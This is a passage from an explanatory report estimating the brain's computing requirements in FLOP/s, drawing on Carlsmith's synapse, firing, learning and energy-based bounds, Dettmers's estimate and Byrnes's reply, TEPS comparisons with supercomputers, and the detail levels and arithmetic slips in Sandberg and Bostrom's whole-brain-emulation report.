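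That range is for a program that does nothing at a synapse until a spike arrives. Many brain simulations update every synapse at fixed intervals. Even with one operation per update, updating every millisecond takes 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. Carlsmith regarded the extra work as an engineering problem, not something the brain's tasks require. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2009), for example, ran a large cortical simulation that updated neurons at every step but synapses only when a spike arrived.

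Working out when neurons fire can add substantially to the computation, even though the brain has at least a thousand times as many synapses as neurons. The program has to keep checking each neuron because the time of its next spike isn't known in advance. If the program recalculates each neuron's voltage a thousand times a second, while each synapse receives at most one spike a second, the more frequent calculations make up for the smaller number of neurons.

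Carlsmith priced three simple models of the decision, all of which ignore the neuron's shape:

| Model | Operations | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| The unit common in artificial neural networks, which sums its inputs and sets negative totals to zero | 1 every 10 milliseconds | 10^13 FLOP/s |
| Eugene Izhikevich's two-equation model, which reproduces many known firing patterns | 13 every millisecond | 10^15 FLOP/s |
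| The Hodgkin–Huxley model, the classic equations for how a cell's electrical channels produce a spike | 120 every 0.1 milliseconds | 10^17 FLOP/s |

He considered the Hodgkin–Huxley model more than the brain's tasks require, and used it as his upper figure. Simple models predict spikes fairly well under some conditions. Brette and Gerstner (2005) found that one of them reproduced 96 percent of the spikes of a more detailed model to within two milliseconds. Naud and Gerstner (2012) reviewed tests on real cells, in which such models reproduced 60 to 82 percent of the predictable spikes in pyramidal cells, the main type of neuron in the cortex. But the experimenters in those tests injected current straight into the cell body, which bypasses any processing in the dendrites.

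A circuit of about 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters offers another kind of test, because its function is known. It produces rhythms that drive the stomach muscles. Prinz and colleagues (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the circuit and found that very different settings could produce much the same rhythm, so the exact biophysical values do not seem to matter for that function. Eve Marder, who studies the circuit, told Carlsmith that its biophysics also lets it move smoothly between modes of operation, which most models cannot do.

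The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate because neuroscientists do not agree on how the brain learns. In the classic account, a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on the activity of the two neurons it connects. Programs that follow such rules use roughly three to five operations per change. The standard training method for artificial networks roughly doubles or triples the computation needed to run them. Some changes are also rare. Zuo and colleagues (2005) found that only 3 to 5 percent of the tiny spines on which many synapses sit disappeared over two weeks in adult mice, and a similar share formed. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 operations per arriving spike for learning, which does not change the overall range.

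Carlsmith was less sure of this step than of most others. Konrad Kording, one of his experts, suggested that the brain might also tune its ion channels, the molecular gates that control a neuron's voltage. The brain has far more ion channels than synapses. A 2025 experiment by Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama also complicates the classic account. They followed individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice learning a task, and found that synapses on different parts of the same neuron changed according to different rules. On some dendrites, a synapse's change depended on whether its neighbours were active at the same time, and on others it depended on the neuron's own spikes. A program that included both rules would need more operations per spike. That seems a reason to prefer the upper part of Carlsmith's learning budget, but not to abandon the budget.

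### What the range supports

Carlsmith's total ranges from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10 percent.

Counting the brain's operations gives an amount of computing that is enough, but not necessarily the minimum. Carlsmith compared this to planning a bridge by counting the bricks in an old one, when a better design might use fewer. He had reasons to think a program could do the brain's work with less computing. Wärnberg and Kumar (2017), for instance, cite evidence that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten dimensions. If groups of neurons represent a few quantities redundantly, a program might compute those quantities directly.

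The ends of the range are less independent than the separate steps make them look. Carlsmith started from one operation per arriving spike and then asked what 10 or 100 times as many would cover, which is partly why his estimates for synapses, firing and learning are similar. He also warned that the experts willing to talk to him may have leaned towards lower estimates. The range is best read as an informed judgement about which simplifications will prove acceptable.

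### Whether one neuron is a network in itself

The estimate assumes that a neuron adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough, a simplification many neuroscientists doubt. Two inputs close together on a dendrite, a branch that carries signals to the cell body, can have a different effect from the same two inputs far apart. Dendrites can also produce their own electrical spikes. Moore and colleagues (2017) found that dendrites in freely moving rats spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies. Spikes use scarce energy, so the dendritic ones presumably do something useful.

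Useful processing need not be expensive to imitate. Carlsmith gives an argument from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. Take a neuron with 1,000 inputs. A point neuron performs 1,000 additions and then one threshold-like function, which might cost 10 operations, for a total of 1,010. Now divide the inputs among ten branches. Each branch adds up 100 inputs and applies its own function, and the cell body combines the ten results:

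10 × (100 + 10) + (10 + 10) = 1,120

The second neuron can do more interesting things but requires 11 percent more computation. Because dendrites form a tree, they cannot have more branch points than inputs, so with these operation counts the total computation can rise at most about elevenfold.

The argument is weaker than it looks against Carlsmith's own budget, because it depends on the program processing all 1,000 inputs at every step. If the program works only when spikes arrive, at one spike per second per synapse, it performs about one addition per millisecond. Recalculating 100 branches every millisecond would then multiply the computation by a hundred or more. The branches would add little computation only if the program could skip recalculating them most of the time.

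Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) obtained the most striking evidence that simulating a neuron takes a lot of computing. They fed random spikes into the 1,278 synapses of a detailed computer model of one large pyramidal cell, and trained artificial neural networks to predict the model's output from its input. They needed a network with seven layers of 128 channels each to predict the cell's spikes accurately to the millisecond. That network also captured about 95 percent of the variation in the cell's voltage.

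The difficulty came mostly from the NMDA receptor, a molecular gate at the synapse that opens fully only when the voltage around it is already raised. This allows nearby inputs to amplify each other. When the researchers removed the receptors' voltage-dependent effect from the model cell, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

Carlsmith calculated how much computation the large network requires. For each millisecond of the cell's activity, the first layer performs 1,278 × 35 × 128 multiplications, or 5.7 million, and the other six layers together perform 3.4 million. With one addition for each multiplication, simulating a single neuron takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, the total is 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, two million times his central figure of 10^15.

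The multiplication treats every neuron as one of the most elaborate cells in the cortex. More than half of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, which are tiny and have about four dendrites each. But leaving them out would reduce the total by less than a factor of three, so the case against 10^21 needs a different argument.

One reason for doubt is that the network's size is only an upper limit on what is needed to reproduce the cell's behaviour. The researchers acknowledged that a smaller network might do as well, and *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler et al., 2023) later described one. This model, which has slowly fading internal memories and branch-like processing of its inputs, matched the behaviour of the same simulated cell with fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, where the earlier network had millions. If each of those numbers requires two operations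 per millisecond, the whole brain needs about 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. That is still above Carlsmith's range, but about a thousand times lower than the estimate based on the earlier network.

Imitating an object can also take far more computing than the object performs. Carlsmith's example is the V100, a graphics chip with about 2 × 10^10 transistors that step a billion times a second. Someone who did not know how the chip worked might budget one operation per transistor per step and conclude that it performs 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Its real capacity is about 10^14 FLOP/s, some 200,000 times less. Similarly, predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, even though a hurricane could not be used to do the supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues trained their network to match individual spikes and small changes in voltage, and much of that detail may not affect what a person does.

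They also proposed testing how much the cell can compute by training a living pyramidal neuron to do something their network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that simple models leave out a great deal. Paul Christiano, another technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, was very sceptical that a single neuron could do this. Until somebody shows that a neuron can perform a task that difficult, we can infer little about how much the brain computes from the 10^21 figure, which measures the computing needed for one way of copying the cell's behaviour.

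### Glia and chemical signals

Neurons also communicate without standard synapses, and the brain contains about as many non-neuronal cells as neurons. Most of the non-neuronal cells are glia. Astrocytes, the star-shaped glia that wrap around synapses, clearly do more than support neurons, which biologists long thought was all glia did. Mu and colleagues (2019) found that astrocytes in zebrafish keep track of failed attempts to swim and eventually make the fish stop trying.

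In 2025 Lefton and colleagues reported in *Science* that noradrenaline, a chemical the brain releases when an animal is alert, changes the strength of synapses in mice by acting on astrocytes, which then send a second chemical signal to the synapses. The effect did not depend on the neurons' noradrenaline receptors. A model containing only neurons would not reproduce this mechanism correctly.

Such findings show that glia matter to what the brain does, but an important process can still require little computation. Carlsmith judged how much computation each kind of signal would add by how fast it is, how precisely it targets cells and how often it occurs. Many chemical signals drift through the fluid between cells and affect whole groups of cells over seconds or minutes. A nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release one packet of a neuropeptide, a larger and slower messenger than the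 usual synaptic chemicals. A program could represent many such signals with a few slowly changing numbers for each region.

Glia also use little energy. Zhu and colleagues (2012) estimated that a non-neuronal cell in the human brain consumes about 3 percent as much energy as a neuron. If glia did most of the brain's computing, they would be doing it with a small fraction of the brain's energy, and it would be odd that we hadn't evolved more of them. Even if each glial cell took as much computing to model as a neuron, the total would only about double.

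Carlsmith left out electrical synapses, which are direct channels between neighbouring cells, mainly because neuroscientists seem to treat them as minor. This is a weaker argument than the one from speed and energy. Electrical synapses pass current continuously, so a program might have to update them a thousand times a second, compared with once a second or less for an ordinary synapse. They would account for most of the computing unless they were about a thousand times rarer than ordinary synapses.

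### Dettmers's estimate and the reply to it

In a blog post, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers (2015) used a different method to reach an estimate of 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s. He argued that Kurzweil had relied on outdated neuroscience, and compared a single neuron to a convolutional network, a layered program of the kind that then led in image recognition. Such a network slides small filters across an image and keeps the strongest responses. Dettmers argued that dendritic branches filter their inputs in a similar way, and that a dendritic spike, which boosts the signals in nearby branches, resembles the step that keeps the strongest response. He concluded that a technological singularity was unlikely this century.

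Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wrote out the multiplication in *Comments on "The Singularity Is Nowhere Near"* (2021):

(8.6 × 10^10) × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) = 1.075 × 10^21

The first two terms are the number of neurons and the number of updates per second. The third is 10,000 synapses with five moments of recent history each, and the last is 250 dendritic branches, also with five moments each. The formula therefore counts every pairing of a synapse with a branch of the same neuron, at every combination of their recent moments.

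Byrnes objected that most of these pairs have nothing to do with each other. A synapse sits on one branch and affects distant branches, if at all, only through some overall quantity, such as whether its own branch is spiking. A program can process the synapses first and then combine the results branch by branch, so the two numbers should be added, not multiplied. That lowers the computation per neuron about 250-fold. The program also doesn't need to compare every past moment with every other, because it can keep a running record of the neuron's state and update it at each step. This removes most of another factor of 25. Most synapses have received no spike in the last few hundred milliseconds, which reduces the computation by a further factor of about ten. Together, these corrections lower the estimate about 50,000-fold.

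Dividing 10^21 by 50,000 gives 2 × 10^16, which is inside Carlsmith's range. Byrnes asked readers not to treat this as his own estimate, since he was only arguing against Dettmers's. He deferred to Carlsmith for an actual estimate. In December 2025 he added a note that withdrew some of the post's opening remarks but said he was more confident than ever in this part of the post.

Dettmers's inputs also give reason to doubt his estimate. He included five past time steps because people take up to about 200 milliseconds to recognise an object, which is six frames of video at 30 frames per second. But the formula updates each neuron 200 times a second, so five steps cover only 25 milliseconds. At 30 updates per second, the total would be almost seven times lower. The formula also gives all 86 billion neurons 10,000 synapses each, although he notes elsewhere in the post that 50 billion of them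 are granule cells with about 15 inputs each.

Dettmers argued that we shouldn't expect a program to be more efficient than the brain. Brains use so much energy, he said, that evolution must have made them about as efficient as they can be, and it is arrogant to expect to do better before understanding how they learn. But evolution saved energy and materials in living cells, not digital arithmetic. A process that takes a cell almost no energy can take a lot of computing to simulate, and vice versa.

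He also called his figure a lower bound, because it leaves out glia, gene regulation, chemical signalling inside the cell and signals that travel backwards into the dendrites. He quantified only the effect of the backward signals and similar reflections in the axon, which he thought might almost double the total. The omitted processes would have to multiply Byrnes's corrected figure by 50,000 to bring it back to 10^21, and many of them work over seconds, minutes or hours.

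## Upper limits from energy, and a comparison by communication

Whether the brain needs 10^15 or 10^21 FLOP/s depends mostly on how much computing happens inside each neuron. The brain's energy use can set an upper limit without an answer to that question. If every useful operation uses at least some minimum amount of energy, the brain's 20 watts can power only a limited number per second. Researchers have also compared brains with computers by how fast they move information, which is easier to estimate in a brain than computing speed.

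Some physical limits are too high to rule out any of the estimates in dispute. According to Carlsmith, Lloyd (2000) calculated that a one-kilogram laptop could in principle perform 5 × 10^50 operations per second, with a memory that would look like a thermonuclear explosion.

### The cost of moving a nerve impulse

The computer scientist Ralph Merkle derived a far lower limit in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), from the energy it takes to send spikes along the brain's wiring. Many axons are wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulating sheath with a gap about every millimetre, and a spike jumps from gap to gap. Each jump discharges a stretch of membrane, which the cell must then recharge like a small capacitor.

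Merkle estimated the capacitance C of one gap and the insulated stretch next to it at 9 × 10^-13 farads, and the voltage V behind the discharge at 0.11 volts. The energy of one jump is then

½CV² = ½ × (9 × 10^-13) × 0.11² ≈ 5 × 10^-15 joules.

He estimated that the brain uses 25 watts and assumed that 10 of them go to useful computation. Dividing 10 watts by 5 × 10^-15 joules per jump gives at most 2 × 10^15 jumps per second.

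To convert jumps into operations at synapses, Merkle needed the average distance between synapses. A person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds, and a signal takes a millisecond to cross each synapse, so it can cross at most 100 synapses in that time. It also travels about 100 millimetres, from the eye to the back of the brain and a little further. This implies one synapse per millimetre, so the brain performs at most about 2 × 10^15 synaptic operations per second. Merkle's final range, 10^13 to 10^16, also drew on a synapse count and an estimate based on the retina.

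The conversion is the weak step because Merkle counted the synapses that a signal crosses one after another, but an axon branches, and a single spike can reach thousands of synapses at once. If synapses were a millimetre apart, 10^14 of them would need 100 million kilometres of axon, two-thirds of the distance to the sun.

Lennie's estimate of the cortex's energy use, the main basis of Carlsmith's firing rates, avoids this problem because it covers all the energy a spike requires, including its effects at synapses. He estimated that each spike uses 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, the chemical that cells use as fuel. This is about 2.5 × 10^-10 joules, the energy of 50,000 of Merkle's jumps. At that rate, 10 watts would power 4 × 10^10 spikes per second. If each spike reaches 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, the total is 4 × 10^13 to 4 × 10^14 signals per second, which is lower than Merkle's limit but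 inside his range. But the calculation treats every neuron as a cortical one, and the tiny cells of the cerebellum presumably use less energy per spike.

### Landauer's principle

Merkle's limit depends on how neurons happen to be built. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed a limit that applies to any device that erases information. Erasing a bit means resetting it to a standard value, say 0, whatever it held before. Two possible states become one, so the entropy of the memory falls (entropy measures how many physical arrangements a system could be in). The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the memory loses, and they gain it as heat. The minimum heat for each bit is

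kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69. Body temperature is about 310 kelvins, so erasing a bit in the brain takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. On 20 watts, the brain can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

Most physicists accept the principle. Bérut and colleagues (2012) tested it with a microscopic particle that could sit in either of two traps, and found that the heat from erasing its position approached Landauer's minimum as they erased it more slowly. The principle is harder to apply to a brain. David Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, pointed out in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020) that Landauer's original formula covers only a simple case. He thought a rigorous calculation for the brain would take a large research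 project. The brain spends an estimated 25 to 40 percent of its energy on upkeep, such as making proteins, but excluding that energy would lower the limit by less than half.

### From erased bits to FLOP/s

An ordinary FLOP erases information. Adding or multiplying two 8-bit numbers produces one 8-bit number, so it erases at least 8 bits unless the program saves an input. Real circuits also erase bits in the intermediate steps. Hänninen and colleagues (2011) estimated that the most efficient digital design for multiplying two n-bit numbers erases 8n² bits, or 512 when n is 8. Carlsmith also considered measuring the energy of operations in ATP, since each molecule releases about 25 kT, about 36 times the minimum for erasing a bit.

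| Energy assumed for each FLOP | Most FLOP/s possible on 20 watts |
|---|---|
| One erased bit | 7 × 10^21 |
| Eight erased bits | 9 × 10^20 |
| One molecule of ATP | 2 × 10^20 |
| Ten molecules of ATP | 2 × 10^19 |
| 512 erased bits | 10^19 |

These limits would apply to the brain only if it worked by performing FLOPs, which nobody has shown. Carlsmith used his bridge comparison again: if the old bridge is steel, the amount of mortar in it is little help in estimating how many bricks would replace it. To convert a limit on erased bits into one on FLOP/s, he also had to assume that the smallest useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average, and that one FLOP is enough to capture what matters about such an operation.

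Reversible computing shows that the premise about erasure is not a law of nature. A reversible operation erases nothing, because its input can be recovered from its output. Multiplication becomes reversible if the computer keeps one non-zero input, since dividing the product by it recovers the other. A long reversible program saves its intermediate results, copies the answer, and then runs backwards to clear the saved results without erasing them. This takes extra time and memory, but Carlsmith understood the overhead to be manageable. Breaking a number into its two prime factors also requires no erasure, because the number and its factors determine each other, even though finding the factors can take an enormous number of FLOPs.

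Carlsmith's experts still expected the brain to erase a great deal. Jess Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, gave the example of someone dodging a flying rock. Trillions of photons reach the eye, and the brain has to discard most of the information they carry to choose between left and right. Jared Kaplan, then a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, expected computing systems in general to erase roughly one bit per operation, because few procedures do much with a bit before discarding it. Paul Christiano was less sure that erasure is the natural default. He argued that if evolution had found useful reversible mechanisms early, brains might have relied on them from the start.

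The energy that neurons waste is better evidence. A reversible computer saves energy only if its parts give off almost no heat, and the brain's parts give off a lot. A cortical spike dissipates 10^10 to 10^11 kT. Laughlin and colleagues (1998) estimated that cells and synapses use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum for each bit they register. The brain is also warm and noisy, and relies on chemical diffusion, which is irreversible. Christiano was very confident that the brain would need at least ten ATP molecules to do as much useful computing as one FLOP.

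Biology can come much closer to the limit than this. Kempes and colleagues (2017) found that cells assemble proteins using only about ten times Landauer's minimum energy. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, saw no sign of anything like it in biology, but thought a nearly reversible process might still play a part in the brain's computing.

Carlsmith thought it very unlikely that matching the brain's performance takes more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. He was persuaded by the experts' confidence, the evidence of waste and the lower figures from other methods. But he did not consider the bound certain, because the argument from waste hardly uses Landauer's principle. It compares FLOPs directly with the energy neurons use, which gives no particular reason to set the threshold at 0.69 kT per FLOP.

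The bound applies only to functional equivalence, because it assumes that one FLOP can stand in for one brain operation. A program that tracks every molecule in a cell must also compute motion that uses none of the cell's fuel, so it could need more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s without contradicting any physical law.

The brain's energy use gives some reason to doubt estimates that functional equivalence takes 10^21 FLOP/s or more. Dettmers's figure implies about five useful FLOPs per molecule of ATP, and scaling up the neural network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate a single cortical neuron implies about ten. Christiano would have expected at most 0.1, which makes it harder to believe that the brain itself does so much computing.

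### How the brain divides its energy

Much of the brain's energy goes to moving signals around. Levy and Calvert (2021) calculated how much energy the cortex uses for computation and for communication in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*. Its preprint, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, puts computation at 0.1 watts and long-distance communication at 3.5 watts. The total is far below the brain's 20 watts because these figures count only energy delivered as ATP, and only in the cortex.

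At 0.1 watts, Landauer's principle allows about 3 × 10^19 bit erasures per second, about 200 times fewer than at 20 watts. Levy and Calvert also found that neurons compute about 10^8 times fewer bits per joule than the physical ideal, which agrees with the evidence of inefficiency that Carlsmith collected.

The ratio of 35 to 1 depends heavily on what counts as computation. Levy and Calvert lowered their estimate for computation from 0.2 watts to 0.1 as they revised the work. Other researchers have divided the energy budget among parts of the cell instead, with quite different results. Howarth and colleagues (2012) attributed about 44 percent of the cortex's energy to synapses and 16 percent to spikes. Jan Karbowski, in *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012), compared energy use with the density of synapses as brains matured,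 and inferred that synapses use more than half of the cortex's energy in most cases, and often close to 90 percent.

These budgets are compatible with Levy and Calvert's because a synapse both delivers a signal and helps determine whether the next neuron fires, so its energy can be counted as either communication or computation. For the same reason, the ratio cannot be used to work out how many operations the brain performs.

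Computers, too, can use far more energy to move data than to compute with it. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026) cites figures for modern hardware in which adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules (2 × 10^-14 joules), while fetching them from memory can take 1.3 nanojoules, about 64,000 times as much. The paper proposes that artificial networks could save energy by imitating dendrites, which reduce the number of signals that have to travel by combining inputs locally.

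### Traversed edges per second

If communication is the main constraint on both brains and large computers, it may be a better basis for comparing them than arithmetic. Katja Grace of AI Impacts tried this in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (2015), using traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure from the Graph500 benchmark. In this benchmark, a computer builds a huge network of points (vertices) joined by links (edges), then starts from one point and follows the links until it has reached every point it can. Its score is the number of links it follows per second. The task involves little arithmetic, so the score depends mainly on how fast the machine can move data.

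Nobody can run Graph500 on a brain. Grace treated neurons as the points, synapses as the links, and each spike arriving at a synapse as one traversal:

(1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses) × (0.1 to 2 spikes per second) = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS.

The record at the time was 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, held by the American supercomputer Sequoia. By this measure the brain was between roughly equal to Sequoia and nearly 30 times as powerful. Grace guessed that the price of TEPS would fall tenfold every four years. At that rate, renting a computer to match the brain would cost $100 an hour by some time between about 2022 and 2029.

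The record has since risen about eighteenfold. NVIDIA took first place on the November 2025 list with 4.1 × 10^14 TEPS, using 8,192 of its H100 chips in a Dallas data centre. That is 23 times the low end of Grace's range and about two-thirds of the high end. The previous leader, Japan's Fugaku, had scored about 2 × 10^14, according to its operator, RIKEN (2025). *スパコンランキングの結果概要* (2026), published by Japan's science ministry, MEXT, lists Fugaku third in June 2026, behind the American eos-dfw and China's LineShine.

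A high score does not prove that a machine could carry a brain's traffic. NVIDIA's test network had 35 trillion links, at most a fifth of the number of synapses Grace assumed. The search also visits each point only once, according to *854.graph500 s*, SPEC's documentation for a related benchmark. Neurons send signals over the same connections repeatedly, and those signals have to arrive within milliseconds.

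AI Impacts then converted TEPS into FLOP/s. Across eight supercomputers, the median was 1.9 billion TEPS per trillion FLOP/s, or about 530 FLOP/s per TEPS. If the brain has the same ratio, it performs 0.9 × 10^16 to 33.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

The conversion assumes that the brain has the same ratio of arithmetic to communication as a supercomputer, but the brain's ratio is the quantity in dispute. A supercomputer's designers choose its ratio. Since one TEPS here means one spike arriving at one synapse each second, the method amounts to counting arriving spikes, as Carlsmith did, and allowing 530 operations for each. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100, based on what a synapse might do, whereas AI Impacts took its 530 from machines built largely for scientific simulation and acknowledged that it had not investigated how well the ratio fits a brain.

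The ratio of FLOP/s to TEPS varies widely even among computers. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), the announcement of a ranking by arithmetic speed, lists Fugaku at 442 petaFLOP/s, which works out at about 2,200 FLOP/s per TEPS. An H100 performs nearly 10^15 FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision common in AI, so NVIDIA's record machine performs about 20,000 FLOP/s per TEPS. Using that ratio would raise the estimate for the brain nearly fortyfold without any new evidence about brains.

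Christiano got a lower figure by comparing how much data the brain and a computer chip move. Assuming about 10 bits per spike, he estimated that the brain moves 10^9 bytes per second over long distances and 10^11 between nearby neurons. The V100 graphics chip moves 3 × 10^11 bytes per second to and from other chips and 10^12 to and from its own memory. If the brain compares no better with the V100 in computing than in communication, it performs no more than the chip's 10^14 FLOP/s. But Carlsmith noted that the chip compares much less favorably on memory. At one byte per synapse, storing what the brain stores would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together would perform 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

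## How the requirement grows with biological detail

An emulation has to reproduce the brain's internal causal processes, and the amount of computing it needs depends on the smallest part of the brain it represents. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated this requirement for a series of levels, from groups of neurons down to single molecules. Their report grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007, where specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology discussed how to scan a particular brain and run it as software.

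### Pricing each level

The method starts with a choice of the finest component to represent. The next step is to count the state variables, which are the numbers (voltages, say, or chemical concentrations) that the program must store and keep updating. Then

FLOP/s = state variables × operations per update × updates per second.

Sandberg and Bostrom adapted an eleven-level scale from John Fiala, one of the participants, in which higher numbers mean finer detail. The memory required is the number of state variables multiplied by the bytes each one needs. They extrapolated two price trends to estimate the year in which $1 million would buy enough processing. They expected the processing a dollar buys to grow tenfold every 3.7 years for supercomputers and every 6.4 years for commodity computers.

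| Level | Finest component | Variables or connections | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) | Year, supercomputer trend | Year, commodity trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Groups of neurons | 10^13 | 10^15 | 50 | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4 | Spiking neurons and their synapses | 10^15 | 10^18 | 8,000 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Electrical state of each piece of a neuron | 10^16 | 10^22 | 10,000 | 2033 | 2068 |
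| 6 | Concentrations of metabolites and transmitters | 10^18 | 10^25 | 10^6 | 2044 | 2087 |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity | 10^19 | 10^26 | 10^7 | 2048 | 2093 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10^25 | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 | 2111 | 2201 |

Level 6 shows how the figures arise. A neuron's voltage varies from place to place, so modellers divide the cell into compartments, pieces small enough to have nearly the same voltage throughout. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10^16 compartments in the brain, with 100 chemicals to track in each, which makes 10^18 state variables. They allowed 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates per second, because the channels in a neuron's membrane open in about a tenth of a millisecond:

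10^18 × 10^3 × 10^4 = 10^25 FLOP/s.

At one byte per variable, the memory comes to 10^18 bytes, or a million terabytes.

Simulating the brain in finer detail takes more computing but less theory about how the brain works. Physicists understand the mechanics of molecules well, but nobody can specify what a whole brain region computes. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore gave no processing figure for the two coarsest levels of detail, which represent the brain as functional modules.

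The finest levels are out of reach because of their short time steps as well as the number of molecules. At level 10 the program must advance in steps of a femtosecond, a millionth of a nanosecond. Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulations of individual atoms typically cover nanoseconds or less, and a few microseconds at most, while ion channels can take milliseconds or seconds to open and close. They considered it unrealistic to simulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time. Such simulations can still supply measurements for coarser models.

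### Slips in the published figures

Sandberg and Bostrom's spiking-network row gives a total of 10^18 FLOP/s, but its inputs of 10^15 connections, 10 operations per connection and 1,000 updates per second multiply to 10^19. The total would be right for one operation per connection, or for 10^14 connections.

The electrophysiology row has a similar problem. Multiplying the 10^16 state variables by the listed 1,000 operations and 10,000 updates gives 10^23. Using the 10^15 compartments instead of the state variables gives the printed 10^22. But the 1,000 operations are labelled as per compartment per millisecond, not per update. On that reading, multiplying them by the 10^15 compartments and the 1,000 milliseconds in a second gives 10^21.

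An appendix to the report contains a much larger slip. It prices a brain of 10^11 neurons, each with 10,000 compartments, at 1,200 operations per compartment:

10^11 × 10^4 × 1,200 = 1.2 × 10^18.

The figure of 1,200 comes from *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* (Izhikevich, 2004) and is the number of operations needed to simulate the Hodgkin–Huxley equations for one millisecond. The printed total therefore covers only one millisecond of brain activity. Running the model in real time takes a thousand times that many operations per second, or 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. This matches the corrected level 5 figure because both use about the same number of compartments and the same number of operations for each. Without the correction, a brain of finely divided neurons appears to need as little computing as one of simple spiking neurons.

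The same appendix entry gives the memory requirement as 1.12 × 10^28 bits. Storing 14 one-byte numbers for each of 10^15 compartments should take about 10^17 bits. The printed figure is too high by a factor of 10^11, probably because Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied by the number of neurons twice. Zanichelli and colleagues repeated the printed figure in 2025 as the top of the range of storage estimates.

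Sandberg and Bostrom thought exact numbers were unnecessary, because a tenfold error moves a forecast by only about five years. That is fair for the minor errors in the table, but a thousandfold error moves a forecast by 11 years on their faster trend and 19 on their slower one.

### Why the workshop favoured levels 4 to 6

In an informal poll, most participants placed the necessary detail between spiking neurons (level 4) and metabolites (level 6). Two were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought the first emulations might need some elements of levels 8 and 9, which include the states of protein complexes and their locations in the cell. They expected later emulations to run mostly at levels 4 and 5, once researchers had learned which details they could leave out.

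The objection to models coarser than level 4 is that they average over groups of neurons. Fiala argued that an emulation must model at least individual spiking neurons to capture what is specific to one person's brain. Averaging also loses the timing of spikes, which matters because some synapses grow stronger or weaker depending on which of two neurons fired first, with a precision of under 5 milliseconds.

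Other participants thought level 5 was the minimum for individual properties. Unlike level 4, it can represent local processing in dendrites. Fiala expected an emulation to need level 6 or deeper, to capture the contributions of ion channels, chemical messengers inside cells and the randomness of synapses.

The poll is weak evidence, since it records the opinions of a small group with an interest in the subject. The three levels of detail that participants favoured also have very different computing requirements. AI Impacts (2015) summarises them as 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s, a range spanning a factor of ten million.

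The computing requirement also varies widely within a single level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom's 10,000 compartments per neuron are about one per synapse. In a review they cite, Herz and colleagues (2006) concluded that models with only a few compartments can reproduce most of the computations known to matter biologically, except perhaps some of the processing in dendrites. Using five compartments per neuron instead of 10,000 reduces the Hodgkin–Huxley calculation by a factor of 2,000, from 1.2 × 10^21 to 6 × 10^17 FLOP/s, before adding the synapses.

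Zanichelli and colleagues used five compartments per neuron in their more detailed scenario. They judged that simulating a human brain this way would need a cluster close in capability to Colossus, which xAI built from 100,000 H100 chips, but warned that a realistic model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron. Their scenario also omits long-term changes in synapses, so the emulated brain could not form new memories. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that a brain without any synaptic change would have a severely confused mind.

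### The argument that molecules matter

In *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation*, the philosopher Paul Thagard (2002) argued for including deeper levels of biological detail, objecting that models of the mind treat the brain as an electrical device and ignore its chemistry. He described every cell as a small computer. Its inputs are molecules that bind to receptors on its surface, its outputs are the molecules it releases, and chemical reactions among its proteins do the processing. Proteins can act as on-off switches, and one enzyme can amplify a signal by activating hundreds of molecules at the next stage. Other researchers had shown that chemical reactions can in principle carry out any computation a digital computer can.

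Thagard argued that this chemistry changes how a network of neurons behaves. Fast synapses act within about 2 milliseconds, but slower ones start a chain of reactions whose effects last for seconds. Hormones can reach distant cells without a neural connection. A model that contains only spikes and connections would miss the effects of both the slower reactions and the hormones.

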